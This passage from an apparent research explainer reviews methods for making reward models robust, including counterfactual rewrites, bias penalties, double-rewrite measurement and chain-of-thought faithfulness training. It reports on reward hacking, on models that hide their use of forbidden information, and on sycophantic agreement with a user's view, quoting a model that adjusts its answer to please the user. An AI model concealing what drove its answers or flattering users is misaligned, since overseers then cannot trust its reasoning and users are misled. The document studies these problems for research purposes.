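| Matched content | Rewrites the worse answer to match the better one's content but keep its own style | The content may not match exactly |
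| Paraphrases | Rewords an answer without changing its meaning | The meaning may change, and real answers vary in other ways |

Critics trained with any of these ties did better than a critic trained only on the upgraded and degraded answers. The critic trained with irrelevant-question ties scored highest on RewardBench, and the one trained with matched-content ties scored highest on reWordBench. Matched-content ties probably helped there because they pair two good answers to the same question in different styles, which is close to what reWordBench tests.

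For RRM, by contrast, removing the ties made little difference. The ties may matter more for Crome because its rewrites introduce side effects, while RRM only rearranges existing answers.

### What the theorem guarantees

Srivastava and colleagues support Crome with a theorem about a simplified critic. It makes these assumptions:

- Each attribute has only two possible values.
- True quality depends on causal attributes alone, taken singly or in pairs, and only a few of these terms matter.
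- The critic can give weight to causal and spurious attributes, also singly or in pairs.
- Each rewrite flips exactly one causal attribute and holds the others fixed.
- Changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one.

The theorem then bounds the error in the weights the critic learns from the rewritten pairs. The bound grows only slowly with the number of spurious attributes, which formalizes the claim that nobody needs to list them. With five causal attributes, going from 100 spurious attributes to 10,000 would require about twice as many pairs to keep the sampling error the same.

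The last assumption conflicts with Crome's design, which includes the irrelevant questions because changing a causal attribute often changes a spurious one too. In the theorem, the critic also receives the exact difference in true quality between two answers, whereas in real training it receives only a label for which is better.

The bound is also too loose to be useful at the scale of the experiments. With five causal attributes, the bound on the error is at least 4√2 × 4/5, or about 4.5, times the combined size of the true weights. A critic that set every weight to zero would have an error no larger than that combined size. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect the method to work when there are many attributes, but no guarantee for the critics the researchers trained.

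### Penalising attributes named in advance

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use a penalty instead of rewriting answers, because it is hard to halve an answer's length and keep everything else the same. They argue that if a critic ignores length, its scores should be distributed the same way among short answers as among long ones, so they penalize differences between the two distributions.

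The researchers sort answers into groups by length, or by another spurious attribute, and add a term to the critic's loss:

total loss = preference loss + λ × sum of the differences between the groups' score distributions

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The difference between two groups is their maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when their distributions are identical. If scores average 1 among short answers and 2 among long ones, the penalty pushes the two groups' scores closer together.

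It does this even if the long answers in the data really are better. Equal distributions also don't prove that the critic ignores length, because it could overrate long answers to some questions and underrate them for others, and the errors could cancel out. To reduce the risk of removing real differences in quality, the researchers also tried a conditional version, which compares preferred answers only with other preferred answers and rejected answers only with other rejected answers.

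Unlike Crome and RRM, this method has been tested with full reinforcement learning. In one experiment, users suggested an answer and added that they were unsure. The researchers planted a bias by making 80% of the preferred responses begin with "Yes, you are right." They then trained generators with PPO and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary critic, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The penalty reduced that share to 62.6%, and the conditional version reduced it to 19.8%.

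These figures somewhat exaggerate the improvement, because a prompt counts only if all 50 of its responses contain the phrase. The suggested answers were also correct, so the experiment measures whether the generator learned a planted habit, not whether it would agree with a false claim.

The researchers also trained generators to classify reviews as positive or negative, after linking positive reviews to a particular topic. On Yelp reviews, both versions of the penalty raised accuracy substantially. On film reviews that did not mention the topic, average accuracy was 74% with the ordinary critic, 88% with the basic penalty and 61% with the conditional version. The conditional version had worked best against the planted phrase, but it lowered accuracy on these film reviews, and a developer without correct answers to check against might not have noticed the drop.

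The penalty's main limitation is that someone must name each spurious attribute in advance and measure it in every answer. Counterfactual pairs can also target named attributes, with mixed results. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares people's preferences with those of critics trained on pairs that discouraged five biases. The mismatch fell by 22.8% for vague answers and 17.1% for jargon. But it rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for structured formatting, because the original critic had favoured these no more than people did and the training overcorrected.

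Removing one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama generator with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for length from the critic's score. At one setting, the penalty was 4 points per 100 tokens. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the generator became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither change occurred without the length penalty. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so testing only those would have missed the damage.

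Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether a critic has lost a bias or swapped it for another, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Two such critics can get identical results on the fixed set but differ on the answers that a generator produces after optimising against them. The researchers reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found that none had been published with the evidence needed to confirm success. They recommend optimising generators against the corrected critic and measuring other features of the outputs, such as confidence and flattery, along with correctness.

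### What happens when a generator trains against the critic?

Crome's published results cover benchmarks and best-of-n selection, but not training a generator against the critic. No later test of that kind appears to exist, although two experiments from 2026 come closer.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) has the same aim as Crome but uses no counterfactual pairs. Its critic, CausalRM, splits its internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one of them. During training, a second network learns to predict the annotators' preferences from the other part, and the critic learns to prevent this. Information about quality should then end up in the part that determines the reward.

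The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter generators with PPO on math problems and used answer keys as the gold standard. They compared CausalRM with an ordinary critic and two other critics designed to be more robust. The table gives averages over GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of problems.

| Critic | Critic's accuracy on answer pairs | Generator's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
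| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM's accuracy on answer pairs was less than 2 percentage points below the ordinary critic's, but reinforcement learning against it lowered the generator's accuracy by about 19 points, from 66.9%, while the critic's scores diverged sharply from the answer keys. InfoRM was designed to filter out information that is irrelevant to the reward, so designing a critic to remove spurious cues does not guarantee that it is safe to train against. With CausalRM, the critic's scores and the generator's accuracy moved together throughout training.

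The closest test of counterfactual training comes from robotics. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) started with Robometer, a critic that estimates from video how much of its task a robot has completed. They fine-tuned it on examples of failure and then used it in reinforcement learning on a real robot arm.

The failures came from four sources: an operator guiding the arm through mistakes by hand, the robot's existing control model making its own mistakes, a person failing at the task on video, and a simulator altering successful attempts. The simulated failures are the most like counterfactual pairs, because the simulator replays a success up to a chosen stage and then changes one thing, for example by releasing an object too early.

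In a cup-stacking task where some cups were already stacked, the original critic estimated about 50% progress before the robot had moved anything. Training against this critic reduced the robot's success rate on the task from 45% to 5%. In a failed pouring attempt, the critic's estimate rose to 0.77 because the cup was moving, while a person gave the attempt 0.4.

Across three tasks, robots trained with the original critic succeeded in 40% of trials. With critics fine-tuned on failures, the average rose to between 60% and 73.3%, depending on how the failures were collected. Collecting them by guiding the arm by hand gave the highest average, but methods that took less effort came close.

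This is direct evidence that better examples for the critic can lead to better behaviour after full training. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the failures, because the fine-tuned critics also learned from successful attempts at the same tasks. The reward included a person's judgement of whether each attempt had succeeded, so the robot did not rely on the critic alone. Most of the failures also differed from the successes in many ways at once, and the study had no equivalent of Crome's ties.

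Training on ten attempts per task by the robot's own control model improved the critic about as much as training on five hand-guided ones, but training on twenty made it worse than the original. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues could not tell whether the extra data or the longer training that came with it caused the decline.

They also checked whether a critic's scores on 250 recorded attempts predicted the robot's success after training. Across 15 combinations of critic and task, the correlation was 0.40 for ranking attempts and 0.24 for recognising successes, neither statistically significant. Testing on recorded attempts revealed the original critic's failure on the cups, but it was not a reliable way to pick the best fine-tuned critic.

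## What happens when the counterfactual examples are imperfect?

Counterfactual training needs pairs of answers that differ in only one respect, and such pairs are hard to make in text. Cutting the answer about tides to "The Moon's gravity is the main cause" makes it shorter but also removes the fact that most coasts have two high tides a day. If a developer tries to teach a critic to ignore length by labeling the two versions a tie, the critic also learns to ignore the missing fact.

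Srivastava and colleagues call ideal counterfactuals of text intractable and treat Crome's rewrites as approximations. Math is partly an exception because, as *One Bias After Another* (2026) points out, a math answer can become much shorter or longer and still be correct.

A model that rewrites answers also leaves traces of its own style, such as corrected spelling or tidier formatting. If those traces appear mostly in the preferred answers or mostly in the rejected ones, a critic can learn them as a new cue. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, GPT-4o rewrote rejected answers to add a bias such as jargon, and each rewrite was labelled worse than the original preferred answer. A critic could fit these pairs by penalising GPT-4o's rewriting style, even where there is no jargon. The researchers mixed in ordinary comparisons, which should weaken the cue. In Crome, rewrites win some comparisons and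 lose others, so the rewriter's style is a weaker clue to which answer is preferred.

Human editors can cause the same problem. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied text classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. People had edited the training sentences to change the correct label. Sentences with a word like "not" were already more likely to be contradictions, and the edits strengthened this link. On test sentences that contained a negation but no contradiction, classifiers trained on the edited data were right 49.6% of the time, compared with 57.5% for classifiers trained on the same number of ordinary examples.

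Checking the rewrites helps only if the checker detects unintended changes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses two models to score each rewrite from 1 to 10 on how well it makes the intended change and leaves the rest alone. One of them, GPT-5-mini, also wrote the rewrites, and the other, GPT-4.1-mini, comes from the same developer, so both may miss changes that the rewriter tends to make.

### Rewriting twice

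Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measure how a critic responds to an attribute even when the rewrites have side effects. They rewrite each answer twice. The first rewrite adds or removes the attribute, and the second reverses that change. They then compare the critic's scores for the two rewrites and leave out the original:

estimated effect = average of (score of the rewritten version with the attribute − score of the rewritten version without it)

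The rewriter's habits affect both versions, so they tend to cancel out.

To test this, the researchers added typing errors to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. A review's first letter should have almost no effect on the score a critic gives it, but typing errors should lower that score. They then asked GPT-4o to change only whether each review began with a vowel, but GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors. The table shows the scores for one review.

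| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typing errors | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would mean that an opening vowel lowers the critic's score. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is the right answer. Across all the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the researchers added typing errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

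The method can also separate a small effect from a large side effect. One answer that Reber and colleagues rewrote was an untidy paragraph about video games, which a critic scored at 0.117. A longer version scored 0.155, an apparent gain of 0.038 from length. When GPT-4o shortened the longer version, the score was still 0.147. The two rewrites differ by about 0.007, so roughly four fifths of the apparent gain did not come from length and probably came from tidier writing.

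Reber and colleagues then measured several leading critics with both RATE and the simplest method, which subtracts the average score of answers that lack an attribute from the average score of answers that have it. The simple method gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness. The researchers suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of comparing averages in this way. One of the critics was designed to correct biases in an earlier critic, including a preference for length. The improvement was smaller by RATE's estimate than it first appeared, and the new critic may have started to penalise complexity.

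A developer who overestimates a critic's length bias may correct it too strongly. *One Bias After Another* cites an earlier finding that methods for removing length bias often overcorrect and produce poor results.

The cancellation depends on two assumptions:

- The rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o must be as likely to correct typing errors when it adds the attribute as when it removes it.
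- The critic's score is a sum, with one part for the side effects and another for the attribute and everything the rewriter leaves alone. If a critic rewarded length only in untidy answers, RATE would miss this, because both rewrites are tidy.

The first assumption can easily fail for length. Suppose a critic gives one point for each correct fact, regardless of length, so the full answer about tides scores 2. Shortening it removes the second fact and lowers the score to 1. If the rewriter then lengthens it with padding, the score stays at 1, and RATE correctly estimates that length has no effect. But if the rewriter adds a fact about the Sun's gravity, the score returns to 2, and RATE wrongly estimates that length is worth one point.

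Some attributes also don't apply to every text. GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to be positive, then rewrote the result to be negative, and the final version asked whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues found such cases by reading the rewrites, since no objective measure of rewrite quality exists.

Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice costs about $60, so RATE is cheap enough for routine use. It only measures a critic, but developers could try to improve one by using both rewrites as a training pair. Both texts would then have the rewriter's style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used double rewrites to measure biases, but its training pairs contained single rewrites.

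### Using counterfactuals only as probes

*DynaCF* uses the edited answers to find which of the original comparisons the critic currently judges by surface features, and gives those comparisons less weight. It does not add the edited answers to the training examples.

For each comparison, fixed rules produce several edited versions of the preferred answer. The rules remove headings and bullet points, cut repetition, replace confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones, and shorten the answer if it is much longer than the other one. An automatic check discards versions that share too few words with the original. For math and code, it also requires every number to stay the same. Using rules instead of a model to make the edits avoids introducing the model's style, but a rule can still delete something useful.

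The critic scores each edited version against the unchanged rejected answer. The sensitivity, s, then determines the weight:

s = average absolute change in the reward margin + μ × share of edited versions with a negative margin

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

The number μ sets the size of an extra penalty for edits that make the critic favour the rejected answer.

Suppose the original margin is 1.5 and two edited versions have margins of 1.2 and 1.0. The changes are 0.3 and 0.5, which average 0.4. Neither margin is negative, so there is no extra penalty. The sensitivity s is therefore 0.4, and the weight is 1 − s, or 0.6. If the edited versions instead have margins of 0.4 and −0.2, the changes are 1.1 and 1.7, which average 1.4 even before the penalty for the negative margin. Since 1 − s is then below zero, the comparison gets the minimum weight of 0.1.

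The label in the second case may be correct, but the critic's output seems to match it mainly because of presentation. Training on this example at full weight could therefore make the critic rely more on presentation.

The formula penalises every negative margin, even when the critic already favoured the rejected answer before the edit. Suppose the critic favours a polished, wrong answer over a plain, correct one. Training on this comparison could teach the critic to rely less on polish, but the formula gives the comparison less weight. Applying the penalty only when the original margin was positive would avoid this.

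The researchers trained critics based on Qwen3 models and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs. On its Hard pairs, where surface features are a poor guide to quality, the 4-billion-parameter critic's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0%. Style no longer misled this critic more often than not, but it still did no better than guessing. The 8-billion-parameter critic rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Accuracy on Easy pairs hardly changed for either critic. Training took about 12% more computation.

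The timing of the sensitivity measurements turned out to be crucial. The table gives results for the smaller critic.

| When the sensitivities were computed | Hard pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Once, before training | 38.5% | 66.4% |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 40.2% | 67.7% |
| Every 20% of training | 44.1% | 70.6% |
| Every 5% of training | 48.4% | 72.6% |
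| Throughout training | 50.0% | 73.1% |

Computing the sensitivities only once, before training, produced a worse critic than ordinary training did. At that point the critic hasn't learned which surface features go with preferred answers, so its sensitivities poorly predict the shortcuts it will pick up later. Some reliable comparisons needlessly lose weight, while others that later encourage shortcuts keep their full weight. The results also show that reducing the weight of comparisons helps only if they are chosen to match what the critic is currently doing.

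The researchers also trained on the edited answers as additional labelled pairs. The average over three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 74.4% when these pairs had a small weight and to 73.8% when they had a larger one. Both drops are small, and the experiment doesn't test Crome's approach, because none of these edits was meant to make an answer better or worse.

DynaCF probes only the preferred answer, so it can miss surface features of the rejected one that affect the margin. Its rules also cover only four kinds of surface feature: length, formatting, verbosity and tone. DynaCF does not train a generator against the critic, so its evidence is limited to benchmark accuracy.

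### Attributes that nobody varied

A set of counterfactual pairs tests a critic only on the differences the pairs contain. Suppose the pairs about tides vary facts, length and formatting, but none of the answers cites a source. A critic that adds two points for any citation, even an invented one, fits these pairs as well as a critic that doesn't. If a generator sometimes invents citations, training it against the critic that rewards citations will make the invented ones more common.

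Adding citations to the list fixes that case but leaves unlisted attributes uncorrected. Lamparth and colleagues point out that correcting several biases at once doesn't solve the problem if developers still check the critic only on a fixed set of answers.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes a more general argument, based on the economics of employment contracts. When an employer measures only some of a worker's tasks, the worker shifts effort towards those tasks. The paper argues that reward hacking is similarly unavoidable whenever an evaluation covers fewer aspects of quality than people care about. It also argues that the problem grows as AI agents gain tools, because the ways of combining tools multiply faster than developers can write evaluations. This mathematical argument about optimised agents doesn't predict how much damage a particular gap in an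 evaluation will do.

Counterfactual edits can also do harm by leaving a relevant attribute unchanged. In one of Joshi and He's examples, a picture shows two children eating pizza, and an editor changes "two children are eating" to "two children are drinking". A classifier trained on such edits can learn to check only the verb, and then miss the error in "three children are eating".

Joshi and He prove that, in a simple linear model, training on incomplete edits can be worse than training on none. This happens when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the total signal from the features that determine the label. Similarly, in their experiments, classifiers trained on edits that inserted words scored 79% on new edits of that kind but only 55% on edits that changed a negation, compared with 69% for classifiers trained on ordinary data. Training on some broader kinds of edit transferred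 well to other kinds, and covering more kinds with the same number of examples improved accuracy on a different dataset.

The same model also provides the best theoretical answer to the worry about unlisted spurious attributes. If the edits change every feature that determines the label and nothing else, a model trained on them learns to ignore all the spurious features, including those nobody thought of. However, edits this complete and clean are hard to make.

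Experimental evidence also suggests that insensitivity to some changes carries over to others. Srivastava and colleagues found that their main Crome critic did better than the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of altered input in reWordBench, although its training targeted none of them.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested the idea more directly by training a critic to ignore only one kind of change, paraphrasing. They added a penalty to its training loss:

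loss = (score − human rating)² + 10 × (score − score of a paraphrase)²

They then tested the critic on the benchmark's full set of 28 kinds of altered input. The table compares it with an ordinary critic.

| Category | Unaltered: ordinary | Unaltered: with penalty | Altered: ordinary | Altered: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat-Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
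| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

On Chat-Hard, alterations other than paraphrasing lowered the ordinary critic's accuracy by 17.1 percentage points and the new critic's by 8.9. About half of the difference between these drops comes from the new critic being less accurate on unaltered inputs. On altered inputs, it was still more accurate than the ordinary critic in three of the four categories, so some of the benefit seems to carry over. The exception was safety, perhaps because the critic's training data had no examples aimed at it.

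The new critic also chose better answers in best-of-64 selection. Across the study's comparisons, some of which used generators fine-tuned on the selected answers, outputs obtained with the new critic won up to 59% of the time against those from the ordinary critic. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the outputs and had also written the training paraphrases, so it may share some preferences with the new critic.

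Wu and colleagues chose all their alterations in advance, without tailoring them to any critic. They expect alterations optimised to fool a particular critic to do more damage. Training a generator against a critic is one way to find such alterations.

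## Can counterfactuals show whether the generator understands, or teach it to?

A student can answer a problem correctly from memory. One way to test whether they understand it is to change the problem so that the memorised answer becomes wrong.

### Testing with an unfamiliar rule

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* with two Qwen2.5 models (3 billion and 7 billion parameters) that they had trained on competition mathematics using GRPO. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, rewrite a set of test problems. In each problem, it replaced a familiar mathematical rule with an invented one, stated the new rule in the problem, and worked out the new answer. A response counted as correct only if it followed the invented rule.

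For example, the usual way to count the divisors of 12 is to write it as 2² × 3¹, add 1 to each exponent and multiply the results, which gives 3 × 2 = 6. In one altered problem, the rule is to add the results instead, so the answer becomes 3 + 2 = 5. The model factored 12 correctly but still answered 6. In another, addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division, so 3 × 0 − 2 means 3 × (0 − 2), or −6. The model multiplied first, as usual, and got −2.

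The larger model's accuracy was 74.8% on standard problems and 41.2% on the altered ones. The smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 93% to be unambiguous and 95% to be solvable, so faulty problems probably explain only a small part of the drop. But one published example defines speed as time divided by distance and gives the answer in kilometres per hour, when the unit should be hours per kilometre.

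These results show that a model can do well on standard problems and still ignore a rule it has been given. They don't show that reinforcement learning caused this, because Chen and colleagues did not test the original models on the altered problems. The reward also depended on whether the final answer was correct, not on a learned critic's score.

A student can also understand arithmetic and still ignore an invented rule. Changing a number in the problem, such as how many more pictures Quincy drew, tests understanding without requiring the student to suppress a habit. With invented rules, it would help to count the wrong answers that exactly match the familiar rule's result, since the others may be ordinary miscalculations.

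The same study gives a reason not to rely on standard test sets alone. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.04% on the mathematics test after practising on the training problems, and 74.00% after practising on the test problems. These scores are too close to show whether a model has practised on the test.

Chen and colleagues also trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five groups of problems, each less similar to the training problems than the last. The larger model gained 7.25 percentage points on the most similar group, but the gain shrank with each group and became a loss of 2.5 points on the least similar. Each group had only 80 problems, so that loss is just two problems, but the steady decline suggests that some of what the model learned was specific to its training problems.

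### Teaching a classifier with its own mistakes

Counterfactuals can also be used as training data. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses them to correct image classifiers that rely on spurious attributes. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

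Suppose a classifier has to recognise blond hair, but few of the men in its training photographs are blond. It may learn to treat being male as evidence against blond hair. The method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, works as follows:

1. The student classifies a photograph of a blond woman as blond.
2. An image-editing model alters the photograph until the student changes its answer. The result might be a man who still has blond hair.
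3. A teacher compares the two images and decides whether the hair colour really changed.
4. If it did not, the altered image joins the training data with its original label, "blond".
5. The student trains on the enlarged dataset, and the process starts again.

Nobody has to name the spurious attribute in advance, because the edits are based on whatever the student currently relies on. Repeating the process also keeps the examples up to date, which was crucial for DynaCF's critic.

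The teacher can be a person or a program. Most of the experiments used an "oracle", a second classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation. Another teacher used a map of the relevant features and accepted an edit if most of the change fell within them.

The table shows accuracy averaged over four groups, one for each combination of class (two) and spurious attribute (present or absent). Guessing would score 50%.

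| Task | Spurious attribute | Original student | Best of the other methods | Student after counterfactual teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling or not | A copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair or not | Sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer cells in tissue | The hospital's scanner and stains | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
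| Growth stage of ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Counterfactual teaching did best on four of the five tasks, even though Bender and colleagues gave the other methods perfect information about which images had the spurious attribute.

The gains depended on both the teacher and the image-editing model. On the square task, the oracle, a human and the map-based teacher all improved the student, while a teacher that answered at random reduced it to guessing. On the cancer task, none of three alternative image-editing models improved the student, and two made it worse.

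A classifier resembles a critic more than a generator, so this method may be more useful for training critics. A developer could search for edits that change a critic's verdict and ask a teacher whether each edit really changed the quality. A suitable teacher is hard to find, because nobody has an oracle for open-ended writing and an LLM judge would add its own mistakes to the training data.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts behaviour

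Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. People read this chain of thought to find out why a model gave an answer, but it can leave out what determined that answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reflects what influenced the answer.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes a way to train models to give more faithful reasoning. In the main experiments, the model answers a two-option question both with and without a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one option. A second language model, the simulator, reads the version with the cue and the model's reasoning and answer to it, then predicts the model's answer without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is correct.

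Suppose the model answers B with the cue and A without it. If the model gives only arguments for B when the cue is present, the simulator will probably predict B for the question without the cue and be wrong. If the model instead reasons towards A but then defers to the professor, the simulator can correctly predict A.

Some predictions are easy without any reasoning, so the simulator also makes a baseline prediction from the question and answer alone. Training gives extra weight to cases where the simulator is right only with the reasoning, which means the reasoning helped, and to cases where it is right only without the reasoning, which means the reasoning misled it.

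When the reasoning fails the test, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence. The copy tries up to ten times, stopping when the simulator predicts correctly. The model then trains to produce reasoning that passes and avoid reasoning that fails, and the cycle repeats for up to six rounds.

Hase and Potts measure how well the simulator detects a cue's influence. Recall is the share of influenced answers that it detects. A false positive here means that it blames the cue for an answer the cue didn't change. They combine the two:

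combined score = sqrt(recall × (1 − false-positive rate))

A simulator that always identified the cue as the cause would have 100% recall but also a 100% false-positive rate, so its combined score would be zero. One with 80% recall and a 20% false-positive rate would score 0.8.

On SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b raised recall from 12% to 87% and kept false positives below 3%. The combined score rose by at least 31 points on all four datasets in the main experiment. Predictions made from the answer alone hardly improved, so the gain came from the reasoning.

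Describing the test in the prompt helped much less than training, raising the combined score of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by about 11 points, compared with about 36 for training. Rewriting also worked better than reinforcement learning alone, which took more than ten hours to reach a score that rewriting reached in two. On types of cue absent from training, rewriting scored 81% and reinforcement learning about 67%.

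The method was less successful with other changes to the question. Hase and Potts had a language model write related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a different substance. They kept only the questions that the model and the simulator would answer differently, so the simulator couldn't just predict its own answer. Training improved the simulator's predictions by only about 2 percentage points. On two of the four datasets, predictions from the answer alone also improved, which means that the model's answers had become more predictable without its reasoning becoming more informative.

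Another experiment suggests that this happens because a model can't mention every feature that someone might change later. When Hase and Potts put the cue only in the second question, the model had to guess which cue to discuss, and often discussed the wrong one.

Cues against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect, were also difficult. Training the Qwen3 model on these cues raised the combined score only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. The model learned the training examples perfectly but did not generalise to new questions.

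### Reporting an influence without resisting it

Counterfactual Simulation Training teaches a model to report what influences its answers, but those influences may still change its answers. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's doughnut after he had said he was saving it, and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the user's opinion but did not say that it affected the answer, and answered that the act wasn't wrong because it was minor. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and still answered that it wasn't wrong.

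The training can make a model easier for cues to sway. Reasoning usually gets the extra weight for being helpful when the cue has changed the answer, and the model trains on that answer along with the reasoning. Hase and Potts found that a weight of 5 kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models. Higher weights could increase it, and lower weights could reduce it.

Faithful reasoning can also be wrong. The student that wrote 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 may have accurately described how it reached its answer. A simulator could learn from that description that the student adds badly, but the method doesn't reward the student for adding better.

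### When a critic rewards concealment

Ordinary critics can push explanations in the opposite direction. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave models information they were not supposed to use. In one task, Math Book, the prompt contained the problem's solution and an instruction not to consult it. In the other, BiasQA, the model was told to avoid stereotypes when choosing "his" or "her" for a sentence that mentioned someone's occupation.

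On Math Book, the critic scored correct answers highly, but gave them lower scores if the explanation mentioned using the solution. A model could therefore get the highest score by using the solution and not mentioning it. When the critic selected the best of 16 responses, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that mentioned using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

Better selection explains part of that rise, since accuracy also improved when the solution was absent. The result is clearer on BiasQA, where the critic's choices raised the rate of stereotypical answers from 56.7% to 72.4%, and the gap between answers with and without the occupation grew from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points.

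Ferreira and colleagues correct this with causal attribution, which means testing what an answer depended on. They remove the forbidden information, run the model again, and compare the answers. If the answer changes, then before the critic scores the original response, they add a sentence to it saying that the model used the information. They add the sentence whether or not the explanation already states this, so the model no longer gains an advantage by hiding that use.

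A stricter version adds the sentence only if the original answer was correct (or, on BiasQA, stereotypical) and the new one is not. This reduces false alarms, but on Math Book it requires knowing the correct answer.

The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave an unfaithful explanation. An explanation counts as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when the forbidden information was present, and the explanation didn't mention that the model used it. The researchers trained the model with DPO on pairs chosen by a 27-billion-parameter critic.

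| Training | Math Book, single answer | Math Book, majority of 16 | BiasQA, single answer | BiasQA, majority of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary critic | 27.2% | 33.9% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| Critic informed of any changed answer | 28.3% | 35.2% | 10.7% | 7.5% |
| Critic informed under the stricter rule | 23.6% | 32.5% | 12.3% | 11.7% |

The correction removed the harm on BiasQA and left explanations more faithful than before training, but it made little difference on Math Book. Each task had a single known piece of forbidden information, which made the counterfactual easy to construct.

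### Replacing the simulator with a word search

A program can check whether an explanation mentions a particular word, without a language model as judge. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, insert a single word or a hint into a question. They then train with GRPO, using a reward of 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

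For example, a question describes Jordan staying late to finish a colleague's report and asks why. If adding "secretly" changes the model's answer from being helpful to taking credit, the model's explanation should mention the word. The researchers balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the answer. A model that mentioned every insertion, or none, would therefore receive an average reward of only 0.5.

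Before training, two 8-billion-parameter models showed almost no correlation between what influenced them and what they mentioned in their explanations. After training, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.40 for inserted words, and 0.66 and 0.61 for hints. The paper gives the same hint figures for another kind of training, so one set may be a copying error. In that training, the models learned only to say whether an insertion had changed their answer. It did not teach them to mention the influence in their explanations.

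Cheah and colleagues also looked for signs of gaming and found that the models did not start copying large parts of the question to make sure the right word appeared. Their explanations did become shorter, especially when they mentioned no influence. This makes them less likely to mention the word by accident, but it also gives readers less information. The word search can also miss synonyms.

Another weakness is that, before training, the researchers labeled each insertion by whether it changed the model's answer, and they did not update these labels as the model changed. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model's answers shifting to fit the old labels. The skill also transferred poorly between inserted words and hints, except in a Llama model trained on words, which reached a correlation of 0.18 on hints.

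### Training models to predict their own behaviour

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use behaviour that arises without planted cues. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on many real user prompts, and an AI investigator looks for unexpected responses. The investigator then edits each prompt in several ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

When Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a function called randomNum(max, min), it wrongly treated "max" as the largest possible result in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b" without changing the rest of the code, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, which suggests that the names had caused most of the mistakes.

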